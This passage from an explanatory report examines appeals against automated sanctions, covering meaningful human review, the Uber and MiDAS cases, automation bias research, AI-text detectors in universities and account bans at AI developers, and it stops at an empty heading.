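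Whether or not a platform pauses a sanction during an appeal, it must keep the sanction reversible. Husovec infers from the duty to reverse errors that a platform may at first only disable disputed content, and must keep a copy until the period for internal appeals expires, after which it can delete the content. Accounts need the same protection, because a user who wins an appeal in the fifth month gains little if the platform erased their followers and messages in the second.

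### Deadlines, lockouts and fees

Six months is a generous window for appealing the removal of a single post, but it can be too short for strikes, which last a year at Meta. If a platform combined one-year strikes with the six-month minimum, a strike from eight months ago could still count towards closing Joana's account, even though she could no longer appeal it. She may have ignored it at the time because losing one post about honey and sore throats didn't seem worth an argument.

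Article 20 offers a partial way round this. The platform must reverse a suspension if the complaint shows that the user's conduct "does not warrant the measure taken". Joana can argue that a suspension resting on three false strikes is unwarranted, however old they are. That argument works only if the reviewer will look at the earlier posts again. A warning before the last strike would help too, because she could contest the old ones while her account still worked. Article 23 requires platforms to warn people before suspending them for frequently posting manifestly illegal content, but it doesn't cover ordinary breaches of a platform's own rules.

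Closing an account can also prevent the user from appealing. Article 20 expressly covers suspended and terminated accounts and requires the complaint system to be "easy to access". A platform would defeat both provisions if it put the appeal form behind the login page or sent the notice only to the closed account's inbox. It can instead email a link that identifies the case. It still has to check that the person using the link owns the account, or a hijacker could use the appeal to take it over. A code sent to the registered phone or email address will usually be enough, but if a hijacker has changed those details, the platform will need some other proof.

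Appeals under Article 20 are free. A fee would discourage some hopeless complaints, but also good ones over small sums. Suppose a sanction costs someone €25 and an appeal has a 30% chance of success. The appeal is worth €7.50 on average, so with a €10 fee even an innocent person would lose money on average by appealing. If the organisation refunds the fee to winners, the average cost falls to €7 and the appeal is just worth making, assuming the form takes no time to fill in. Article 23 curbs repeated baseless complaints without charging everyone else.

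### The price of asking for proof

Even a free appeal can put users at risk if they have to hand over sensitive documents. In 2025 a data breach affecting Discord, a chat service, exposed identity documents that users had submitted in age-related appeals. People who had only wanted to show that they were old enough to use an account now had to worry about identity theft, and they could not change their face or date of birth as they could a stolen password.

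Identity documents can settle few disputes. They would prove nothing in the dispute over Joana's caption, but they can establish a user's age, so an organisation is sometimes justified in asking for one. A reviewer checking age needs only the date of birth and some way to connect the document with the user, so the organisation need not ask for the home address.

How long the organisation keeps the documents matters as much as what it asks for. If 1,000 people a week upload a passport and the organisation keeps each copy for a year, a thief who breaks in can take 52,000 copies, compared with 1,000 if it deletes each copy after a week. An outside reviewer may later want to see the evidence, but a short note of what the document showed and who checked it would preserve most of its value. The duty to keep content that Husovec describes does not prevent early deletion, because it covers the disputed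 post and not the user's passport.

Meta's new upload button will cause the same problem on a smaller scale. People who want their accounts back tend to send whatever they think might help, including documents nobody requested. The form should tell them what is useful and which details to cover up.

Demands for proof also deter appeals from people who have no documents or don't trust the company with them. Neither reason has much to do with whether they broke the rule.

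### Signs of failure in the records

A low number of appeals may mean that the sanctions were right, or only that few people got as far as appealing. Suppose an organisation imposes a million sanctions, receives 1,000 appeals (0.1%) and reverses 600. If it then rechecks a random sample of the cases without appeals and finds that 5% were wrong, that would suggest about 50,000 wrongful sanctions that nobody appealed, in addition to the 600 corrected on appeal.

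Counting abandoned forms helps an organisation find where people give up on an appeal. If 10,000 people open the form, 9,000 reach the request for an identity document and 4,000 submit an appeal, more than half of those who reached the request gave up there or later. Some of them may have broken the rules and started an appeal on the off chance of winning. The organisation can check this by reviewing a sample of the abandoned cases, or by removing the request for a random group of users and comparing the results. Outsiders can't do this because platforms don't have to publish how many complaints people started and dropped.

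One way to check a notice is to give it to someone without the case file and ask which post it concerns and what the user could say in reply. This is better than searching the notices for repeated text, which finds identical reasons easily, because repetition isn't always a fault. Article 17 doesn't stop software from writing the notices, as Husovec observes, and 500 copies of the same scam may warrant the same explanation.

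The same search reveals more when run on the answers people receive after they appeal. Article 20 requires a "reasoned decision", and Husovec expects at least a proper response to the user's objections. If Joana's explanation about bees and another user's complaint about a hacked account get the same paragraph in reply, probably no one addressed either.

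## Making internal human review able to change the outcome

Even a reply written specially for Joana wouldn't prove that anyone had reconsidered her case. The reviewer might have understood the point about bees but lacked the power to lift the suspension, or might have seen the software's verdict first and gone along with it. Human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time and authority to change the outcome. The ride-hailing company Uber lost in a Dutch court after arguing that its reviewers met this standard.

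### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. In three of the messages, Uber didn't specify what the driver had allegedly done. The drivers sued in Amsterdam under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone.

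Uber replied that people had made the decisions. Its fraud software applied dozens of rules and raised a signal, and staff on a risk team in Krakow then investigated. Internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's output, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Two employees had to agree to close an account, the law firm De Clercq reports. As described, this process is better than most of those covered so far.

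The district court accepted Uber's review as meaningful human intervention in 2021, but only because the drivers had not contested Uber's description of it, as EU Law Analysis (2021) points out. Because the court found no solely automated decision, it also denied the drivers information about the algorithm.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling for three of the four drivers. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so software alone had made the decisions (translation from Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU*, 2023). Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result or what qualifications and knowledge they had. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or asked for their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, it also saw no case in which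 the risk team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then based its decision on that conversation.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which the court thought made real human intervention plausible. At least one of the four drivers therefore had an opportunity to be heard, although Worker Info Exchange, which supported the claims, writes that the drivers had none.

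The dispute was about how Uber had decided, not whether the drivers had cheated. The court found only that Uber hadn't shown that the two employees had read the cases, not that they had clicked through without reading them. An organisation whose reviewers work carefully but don't record what they considered could lose in the same way. The interview is a rough test, because an interviewer may have already decided, but it at least leaves evidence that someone sought information the software lacked.

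The court ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company, the same day. Three drivers wanted their data, including the "fraud probability score" that Ola assigned to them. WageIndicator's summary of the case mentions no human reviewer, and the main argument was about secrecy. Ola said that disclosure would expose trade secrets and that the drivers, who had help from a union, were abusing their data rights. The court rejected both arguments and ordered Ola to give information complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or challenge it. In a third case, the court ordered Uber to explain to six drivers how the company used automated decisions to set pay and allocate work.

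Metikoš (2023) argues in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that these rulings were only a partial victory for the right to an explanation, because the court limited that right to solely automated decisions. A driver sanctioned by a person who relied heavily on a score may therefore have no right to learn how the score works. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information even though the decision wasn't fully automated.

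In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to carry out the April ruling, according to Eurofound. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a case that began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud, and when it temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings (CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026)).

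Engadget's *Uber hit with a nearly $1 billion fine for automatically deactivating drivers* reports that the conduct dates from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber has appealed. The company says that it never automated permanent deactivations. Newsbeast's *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς* reports that Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated across Europe for low ratings in 2021. Whatever happens to the fine, the authority's reasoning matters for anyone designing a review process, because having two careful reviewers before a permanent ban doesn't cover the temporary block that comes first, and a driver stops earning on the day of the block.

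### Six conditions and how to check them

The Dutch authority consulted on draft guidance about what makes human review meaningful, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and published the final version that July. Under the final guidance, reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The draft warned that someone with formal power to overrule the software "may encounter obstacles in practice", as PPC Land quotes it.

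The table turns this and the Uber ruling into six conditions that an auditor could check from an organisation's records.

| Condition | What to check | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh reviewer | Who made each decision, and who manages them | A moderator hears appeals against their own decisions |
| Full record | What the reviewer's screen displays | It displays a score and a category, but not the earlier strikes |
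| Appellant's statement | Whether the reviewer opened it and any attachments | The attachments sit in a system the reviewer can't open |
| Enough time | Time from opening each case to deciding it | Reviewers refuse long appeals within seconds |
| Authority to reverse | How many proposed reversals take effect | Only reversals need a manager's approval |
| Written reasons | Whether they answer the user's main point | The same paragraph would fit any case |

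Article 20 of the Digital Services Act doesn't explicitly require a different reviewer. This omission matters a great deal when a moderator confirmed the software's flag, but hardly at all when the software decided alone. Joana's full record consists of all three posts that received strikes and the log-in data that links her to the man who threatened the mayor. A reviewer who sees only the hive photograph could correctly remove that strike but leave her suspended because of the phone.

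A reviewer's authority to reverse a sanction is the hardest condition to judge from an organisation chart, because a workload target can remove it without any change to the rules. Suppose a reviewer must close 200 appeals in an eight-hour day. Upholding a sanction takes one minute, and reversing it takes six because the reviewer has to fill in a form and persuade a supervisor. A day with r reversals takes 200 + 5r minutes, and the reviewer has 480, so r can't exceed 56, or 28% of the appeals. If 30% deserve to succeed, even a reviewer who judges every appeal correctly has to reject some deserving ones or miss the target. Making reversals as easy to record as upheld sanctions would probably help more than further training.

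Review time also needs careful measurement. The New Orleans inspectors had to estimate it from the gaps between decisions because nobody had recorded when officers opened each case. Logging the opening time avoids that problem. Organisations should not use the log to set a minimum time per case, since reviewers would learn to leave cases open while they did something else.

### What the law requires

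European and British laws contain most of these conditions somewhere, but none of them sets out all six.

| Law | What it covers | Human role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Where the law allows such decisions, the person can usually obtain human intervention, state a view and contest the result | In force |
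| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Internal appeals at online platforms, except most small firms | Qualified staff supervise, and software can't be the sole basis | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement" | Much the same safeguards as Article 22, with wider permission to automate | These rules took effect in February 2026 |
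| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, including some used for employment and public benefits | The system's design must let people understand, override and stop it | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Digital labour platforms, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps | A person must take any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

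Under Article 22, an organisation may make solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, permitted by law or made with the person's explicit consent, as Hogan Lovells sets out. People subject to such decisions have a right to human intervention. If a human reviewer is meaningfully involved in the original sanction, Article 22 and its right to human intervention no longer apply. A company therefore has a reason to put a reviewer before the sanction and say as little as possible about what that reviewer does. The Amsterdam court made this harder by asking for evidence of the reviewer's involvement.

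In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rules on automated decisions, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a score and that the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee doesn't become a meaningful reviewer just because a separate organisation produced the score. The court's reasoning could also apply to a vendor that sells fraud scores to a company whose staff nearly always follow them.

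Under the Digital Services Act, Joana can appeal whether software or a moderator suspended her. But the Act's term "supervision" is vague. It could mean that an employee decides every appeal, or that software drafts the decisions and an employee checks a few hundred of them each week. The second reading fits badly with the ban on relying solely on automated means, because no person would be involved in most cases. A platform might still try it, and the Act doesn't specify how long the employee must spend or what they must read.

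Article 14 of the AI Act regulates the tool more than the individual case. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output and disregard it, and must remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. Ordinary social media moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the article wouldn't help Joana even after the postponed date.

Of these laws, the Platform Work Directive goes furthest. It covers suspension as well as dismissal, so software alone could no longer block a driver for suspected fraud. Workers can demand written reasons and ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Reviewers must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. That last rule addresses the obstacle the Dutch authority described, though a reviewer punished for missing a target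 after reversing too many decisions may find it difficult to prove that the reversals were the reason.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, disputes the assumption in laws of this kind that a person who can overrule the software will do so when it is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. He also concluded that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty software, since an agency can point to the employee who had the final say. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

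The experiments give a more mixed picture than his conclusion suggests. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. In all three, participants who received advice from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who received equivalent advice from a human expert. In the second study, participants were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third study, which used civil servants, did not find this pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

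There is little sign here that reviewers place special faith in machines. But a reviewer who trusts software only as much as a colleague's note may still trust both too much, and an appellant needs to know whether that is the case.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

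| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The effect is very large, and experience reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. Some of the gap may reflect harder images, and in an appeal, unlike a mammogram reading, someone is arguing that the software made a mistake. But these were specialists working in their own field, and a moderator with a minute per case and no statement from the user is unlikely to do better.

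Making reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's can reduce over-reliance on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people, alongside designs that delayed the software's suggestion or made people ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the suggestion did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an organisation that chooses its review tool by staff preference may choose a less effective one.

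Judging first has a drawback, however. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who committed to a provisional answer were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right, and were no better at telling good advice from bad.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the sanctions under review are wrong. Suppose judging first cuts the share of wrongful sanctions that reviewers uphold from 50% to 30%, and the share of correct ones from 95% to 88%. If 300 of 1,000 appealed sanctions are wrong, reviewers would clear 60 more innocent users and let off 49 more violators. Using the earlier weights of 20 for a wrongful sanction and 10 for a missed violation, this would prevent 1,200 units of harm and add 490. If only 50 of the 1,000 sanctions were wrong, reviewers would clear 10 more innocent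 users and let off about 66 more violators, so judging first would do more harm than good. It therefore suits appeals better than routine rechecks of sanctions that are nearly all correct.

An organisation can measure how much its own reviewers defer to the software. It could plant 200 sanctions that it knows to be wrong among the real appeals, and hide the software's verdict in half of them. If reviewers reverse 80 of the 100 with the verdict hidden and 60 of the 100 with it visible, seeing the verdict probably lowers the reversal rate for wrongly sanctioned users by about 20 percentage points. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The test should include correct sanctions too, because a reviewer who reverses everything would otherwise score perfectly. The results would be close to the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce, and much more informative than a statement that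 a human is in the loop.

### When reviewers disagree with each other

Reviewers who don't defer to the software may still disagree with each other. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Gray Area*, using nearly 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities, whose moderators are volunteers. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators took conflicting actions on the same item. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of the actions.

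The researchers counted bots as moderators, so this isn't the rate at which people disagree. In many of the disputes, a person restored something that a keyword filter had removed. One filter made a mistake any second reader would catch when it deleted a comment containing "entrenched" because the word includes "tren", a string on its list for a banned topic.

The number of disputes of this kind is unclear. Alipour and colleagues report that 46% of the actions in disputed cases belong to cases with a bot, and that 87% of disputed sequences begin with a bot and end with a person. These figures are hard to reconcile, even allowing for differences in the number of actions per case. Disputes among people alone would make up about 7% of all actions by the first figure, but would be much rarer by the second.

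The one-in-seven rate may also be too low, because a case can be disputed only if a second moderator acts on it, and nobody knows how often a second moderator would have disagreed with decisions that only one person made. The communities also volunteered to publish their logs and are mostly political, so the rate could be quite different in other communities.

The type of dispute matters more for designing appeals than the exact rate of disputes. The researchers measured how well a language model could predict the final decision from a comment's text. Compared with undisputed human decisions, its predictions were better when people had overruled a bot and worse when people had disagreed with each other. Disputes were relatively common over trolling and organised raids from other communities, where much depends on what the user intended, and rare over formatting. A second opinion is therefore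 good at catching a filter's obvious mistakes but much less reliable when the rule is vague.

When two moderators disagreed, the one who reversed the other had on average 51 more days of experience. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced ones. That seems generous, since 51 days is a small gap and the study treats the last action as correct, with no independent record of who was right. Senior moderators may just be more willing to overrule people.

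Adding reviewers to each appeal does little to make outcomes more consistent. Suppose 40% of a platform's reviewers would reverse a particular borderline sanction. A user has a 40% chance of winning with one reviewer and a 35% chance with a panel of three deciding by majority. If two users appeal over identical posts, they get different results 48% of the time with single reviewers and 46% with panels, which need three times as many reviewers. The platform would do better to settle what the rule means and give every reviewer the same worked examples. Written reasons help because they show whether reviewers disagree about what happened or about what the rule forbids.

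### Appeals answered by software

Software would at least treat identical posts alike, and companies have other reasons to use it to decide appeals, including the cost of staff. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would give AI a larger role in deciding which accounts to block, and months later it dismissed thousands of employees, including people who did that work. AI also increasingly handles the appeals, according to Infobae's *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report.

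One of the users in that report, Camille Hanson, teaches English online with her husband and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta marked her accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. She clicked the appeal button, and a week later Meta refused it and told her she couldn't ask for another review.

Meta closed the Facebook and Instagram accounts of Jasmine Ault of Toronto without warning in September 2026, and she could reach only chatbots (Karadeglija, 2026, *Toronto woman says Meta won’t let her talk to a human*, The Canadian Press). Ault told CBC News that Meta closed her appeal within minutes and allowed no other, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’*. She also paid US$14.99 for a subscription that she expected to include human support, but a chatbot closed her request for support too, according to *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal*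 (SmarterArticles, 2026), which draws on the CBC report.

These are the users' versions of events, and nobody outside Meta knows why it banned Ault. She suspects someone tried to hack her, because she found suspicious log-in attempts and Meta's records linked her phone number with a person in India. If she is right, her explanation was the most useful evidence in the case, much like Joana's receipt. A decision within minutes leaves almost no time to look into a hacking claim. A person could still have made it, since police officers in New Orleans approved some fines within three seconds.

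Ault complained that she couldn't talk to a human, but talking to one isn't the same as getting a meaningful review. If the support agent couldn't reopen the ban, a conversation wouldn't have changed the outcome. A reviewer who read her statement, checked the log-ins and had the power to restore the account would have been far more useful, even without speaking to her.

A Meta spokesman defended the new tools, saying that they make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and detect 10% more violations. He also said that older AI tools had blocked all five accounts the newspaper asked about. Meta gave no method for these figures in the report, so it is hard to know what counted as a mistake. If the figures are right, and staff wrongly sanction 10 of every 100 innocent users whose cases they see, the new tools would wrongly sanction 8.7.

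If automated tools judge fresh cases more accurately than staff, that would be a good reason to use them for the first decision, but it is little reason to use them for appeals. Every innocent user who appeals is someone the tool got wrong. If the same tool reviews the same material again, it will probably repeat its mistake in nearly all of these cases, however accurate it is on average. Staff would make different mistakes, so they could still clear most of these users.

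A different model, or the same one given the user's statement and new evidence, might do better. Alipour and colleagues tested six language models on a sample of Reddit cases split equally between approvals and removals. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.5, the best model scored 0.59 where people had overruled a bot, but only about 0.51 where people had disagreed with each other. No model can reliably predict a decision that depended on which moderator was on duty. The models tested were small or are now dated, and current ones may well score higher. The tested models also saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, and the best score was only 0.61 even on undisputed human decisions, so the test itself accounts for part of the low scores.

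Article 20 should protect the Hansons, who live in Portugal, but it doesn't cover Ault in Toronto. Even so, the Hansons can't tell from a notification whether an employee supervised the refusal of their appeal. Article 17 requires a platform to disclose its use of automation when it imposes a sanction, but Article 20 doesn't expressly require the same disclosure when the platform answers an appeal.

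Platforms can reasonably use software to find appeals that should obviously succeed, as long as every proposed refusal goes to a person. If software can grant 200 of 1,000 appeals because a keyword filter plainly misfired, reviewers have a quarter more time for each of the other 800. The 200 users get their accounts back sooner. The main risk is that some violators get theirs back too, and a random check can measure how often that happens. Users who win are unlikely to object to an automated decision, but Article 20 covers successful appeals as well, so an employee would still have to supervise the system.

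## Sending a case to investigators

A reviewer with unlimited time and full authority could still get Joana's case wrong, because the platform's records don't show who owned her phone when the mayor received the threats. A reviewer rereads the record that the software used, while an investigator adds to it by questioning the user, collecting documents and talking to other people who know what happened.

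Most cases don't need an investigator. Joana's wouldn't have needed one if the caption had been the only problem. On the earlier scale, a review counts as 1 and the harm from a wrongful permanent ban as 100. If an investigation counts as 10, it is worth opening when it has more than a 10% chance of saving an innocent user from a permanent ban. For an ordinary sanction, whose harm counts as 20, the chance would have to exceed 50%.

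### What should trigger an investigation

| Trigger | What the record may leave open | What an investigator can add |
|---|---|---|
| A grave accusation, such as fraud | Whether the person knew or intended it | The person's own account, and witnesses |
| Linked accounts | Whether one person used both | Proof of who had the device, and when |
| A possibly hijacked account | Who was typing | Log-in history, and the owner's whereabouts |
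| Danger to a third person | Whether anyone is preparing to act | Other accounts, and inquiries by the police |
| A flag that is only an inference | Whether the suspected act took place | Direct evidence, such as payslips or drafts |

Organisations can easily overlook that a fraud accusation may rely on inference. A traffic camera photographs the phone in the driver's hand, but fraud software may find only that two records disagree. Someone, or the software itself, then has to infer that the person lied.

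### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide who qualified for benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. An overpayment can happen because an employer reported the wrong wages, a claimant misread a form, or a claimant lied. Only the last is fraud, so the agency needed evidence of what the claimant knew.

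MiDAS inferred fraud from the agency's data, which was often incomplete. According to Government Technology, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press indicate that a fault in importing data led the system to accuse people without all the information it needed. The records also indicate that officials should have known about the fault more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped running the system without human involvement.

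The agency did very little to investigate claimants' cases. A class action alleged that the software sent out questions and made the determinations itself, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The state later acknowledged that no person had double-checked the conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan. Michigan's Auditor General found that many of the accused never received notice, as Michigan Public (2016) reported, and that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17 (2016). Claimants who failed to contest a finding within 30 days could lose up to four times the alleged fraud from their wages or tax refunds, possibly before they had heard of the accusation.

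Only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal. But the backlog of all unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. One representative told FOX 17 about gathering documents and travelling to a hearing, only for the case to be dropped. The agency was in effect asking appeal judges to do the investigating it had skipped.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. According to Michigan Building Trades (2017), the state re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%). The roughly 7% it upheld was close to the 8% upheld on appeal, so a claimant's failure to appeal was very poor evidence of guilt, even though people who appeal are normally more likely to be innocent than people who don't.

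The 93% covers only the cases the agency reviewed first. It then began reviewing about 28,000 more from the same years, and by May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had looked at, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If the remaining cases were reversed at the same rate, the state was wrong in about 34,000 of some 50,000 cases, or 68%.

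Claimants sued in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, over the seizure of their money without due process. The state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million, and the court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the class had about 3,000 members, so the settlement averaged roughly $6,700 per member before legal fees.

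The agency says computer errors led to about 40,000 wrongful accusations. According to the court order quoted by Michigan Public (2023), the settlement covered only people who had paid, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to "present exculpatory evidence or otherwise be heard". Australia's Robodebt scheme, which also inferred welfare debts from income data, ended in court too.

### Essays flagged by AI-text detectors

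Universities face a similar problem when software flags a student's essay as probably written by AI. Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of which involved AI, according to RNZ (2025). Y94 (2025) reported that its deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called the figures "substantially overstated" and said investigators had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals.

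If the total were right, a quarter would be about 1,500 students. The law firm MinterEllison's *AI in academic investigations* describes the students whose cases were dismissed as "wrongly identified". That goes a little too far, because an investigator may drop a case against a student who cheated if the evidence is thin. We also can't assume that the other three-quarters were guilty. According to NDTV, students had to prove their innocence, and the university's case relied on a single AI-generated report.

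The handling of these cases fell short of Australian Catholic University's own guidance. *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* advised caution with the score from Turnitin, the company that supplied the detector, and asked lecturers for supporting evidence. Turnitin also warned customers not to use the score as the sole basis for action against a student. One nursing student's case took six months. During that time her transcript, which she needed for job applications, read "results withheld". Broadley conceded that investigations had not always been timely. The university dropped the detector in March 2025.

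In England and Wales, students who have exhausted their university's procedure can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports that the OIA published six case summaries about AI in July 2025, along with guidance asking universities to consider the limits of detectors and possible bias against disabled students and those whose first language isn't English. The OIA says in its *Casework note* that it still receives few complaints about AI.

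In one complaint the OIA upheld, a university had called an international student to a viva, an oral examination on the work, after a Turnitin flag. The university decided that the student didn't understand the coursework well enough to have written it. The student replied that the viva had come so long after submission that memories had faded, and that using Grammarly, a writing assistant, had seemed to be allowed (OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025)).

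A viva should add evidence, but in one case the panel recorded a student's innocent explanation as an admission of paraphrasing with AI. The student had told the panel about using Google to find synonyms. Aformeziem (2026) reports in *Catching the wrong students* that the university had never considered whether the detector might be less reliable for people writing in a second language. The OIA partly upheld the complaint.

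In another case summarised in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), the OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted in a viva to using AI for a dissertation but had left it off the declaration form. The university could compare the admission with the form, so it did not need a detector score.

### Why a score can't carry the burden of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to establish the accusation, and it should rest on the organisation that makes it. A score can help to discharge that burden, but how much it proves depends on facts outside the essay:

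odds of guilt after a flag = odds before × (share of guilty people flagged / share of innocent people flagged)

Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-written essays and 2% of honest ones. A flag then makes the odds that an essay is AI-written 40 times as high. If the detector flags 10% of honest essays by second-language writers, a flag on one of their essays makes the odds only 8 times as high. The table uses invented figures to show the chance that a flagged student used AI.

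| Share of honest essays flagged | If 20% of the class used AI | If 5% used AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91% | 68% |
| 10% | 67% | 30% |

The same flag can mean strong suspicion or probable innocence, depending on how many students used AI. Universities rarely know that number, so a panel can't tell which column applies. Three of the four figures exceed 50%, which arguably satisfies the "balance of probabilities", the ordinary civil standard of proof. But a panel that convicted every student at 67% would wrongly convict about one in three, and couldn't tell which ones.

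A student also can't rebut a score the way they could rebut a witness. They can only try to prove that they wrote the essay, which is much easier if they saved every draft. If the panel finds against a student because they have no drafts, it has shifted the burden of proof to the student.

A viva held soon after submission can be much stronger evidence than a late one, though both may look equally thorough in the file. Suppose that, a week after submission, 60% of students who used AI can't explain their essay, compared with 10% of those who wrote their own. A poor viva then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the university waits until 40% of honest students can't explain theirs, and the figure for AI users stays at 60%, a poor viva multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

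Examiners' expectations can also affect how they judge a student's answers. Grundy, in *The Unfairness of AI-Flagged Academic Misconduct Investigations in UK Universities*, argues that starting from a detector flag can taint everything that follows. That seems too strong as a general rule, since an unreliable flag can still lead to reliable evidence. But a university could reduce the risk of bias by hiding the detector's score from the examiners until they have written down their view of the student's answers.

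### Banned accounts at AI developers

AI developers also infer intentions from text. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Appeals amounted to about 3.5% of bans, and about 11% of appeals succeeded, although some appeals may have concerned bans from the previous period.

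The company had banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting*, so the number rose nearly eightfold in six months. The totals don't show why, because they combine bans on people who sought dangerous help with bans on people who signed up from an unsupported country. The second kind may not require any judgment about intent.

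Anthropic still lets banned users log in to their accounts, which is the only way to reach its appeal form. The company says on its help page that its safeguards team "can further investigate" the ban, and warns that replies are taking longer than normal (Anthropic). It doesn't explain there what the investigation involves.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports for January to June 2026 and 28 emergency requests for user data from governments. The company publishes its EU complaint figures in separate data files. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI counts warnings to users as suspensions, so comparing its EU suspensions with Anthropic's worldwide bans would mean little.

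At OpenAI, software flags an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. A small number of cases with signs of serious harm go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). If staff find an imminent and credible risk to others, they notify the police.

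This investigation is designed to find danger, and OpenAI's description of it doesn't mention asking the user anything. Not questioning the user is sensible when a warning might provoke an attack, but it leaves the appeal as the user's main chance to explain. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may" give reasons for a sanction and "may reassess" it on appeal. Articles 17 and 20 of the Digital Services Act require more than this where they apply.

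Some faults can't be seen in a single appeal. On OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug had closed accounts. A reply, apparently from staff, confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts (rvarella, in *Account Deactivated*). The thread doesn't establish that the bug closed the accounts whose appeals were rejected. Still, an investigator who looked at all the accounts closed that week could find such a fault much faster than reviewers handling appeals one at a time.

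### The account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

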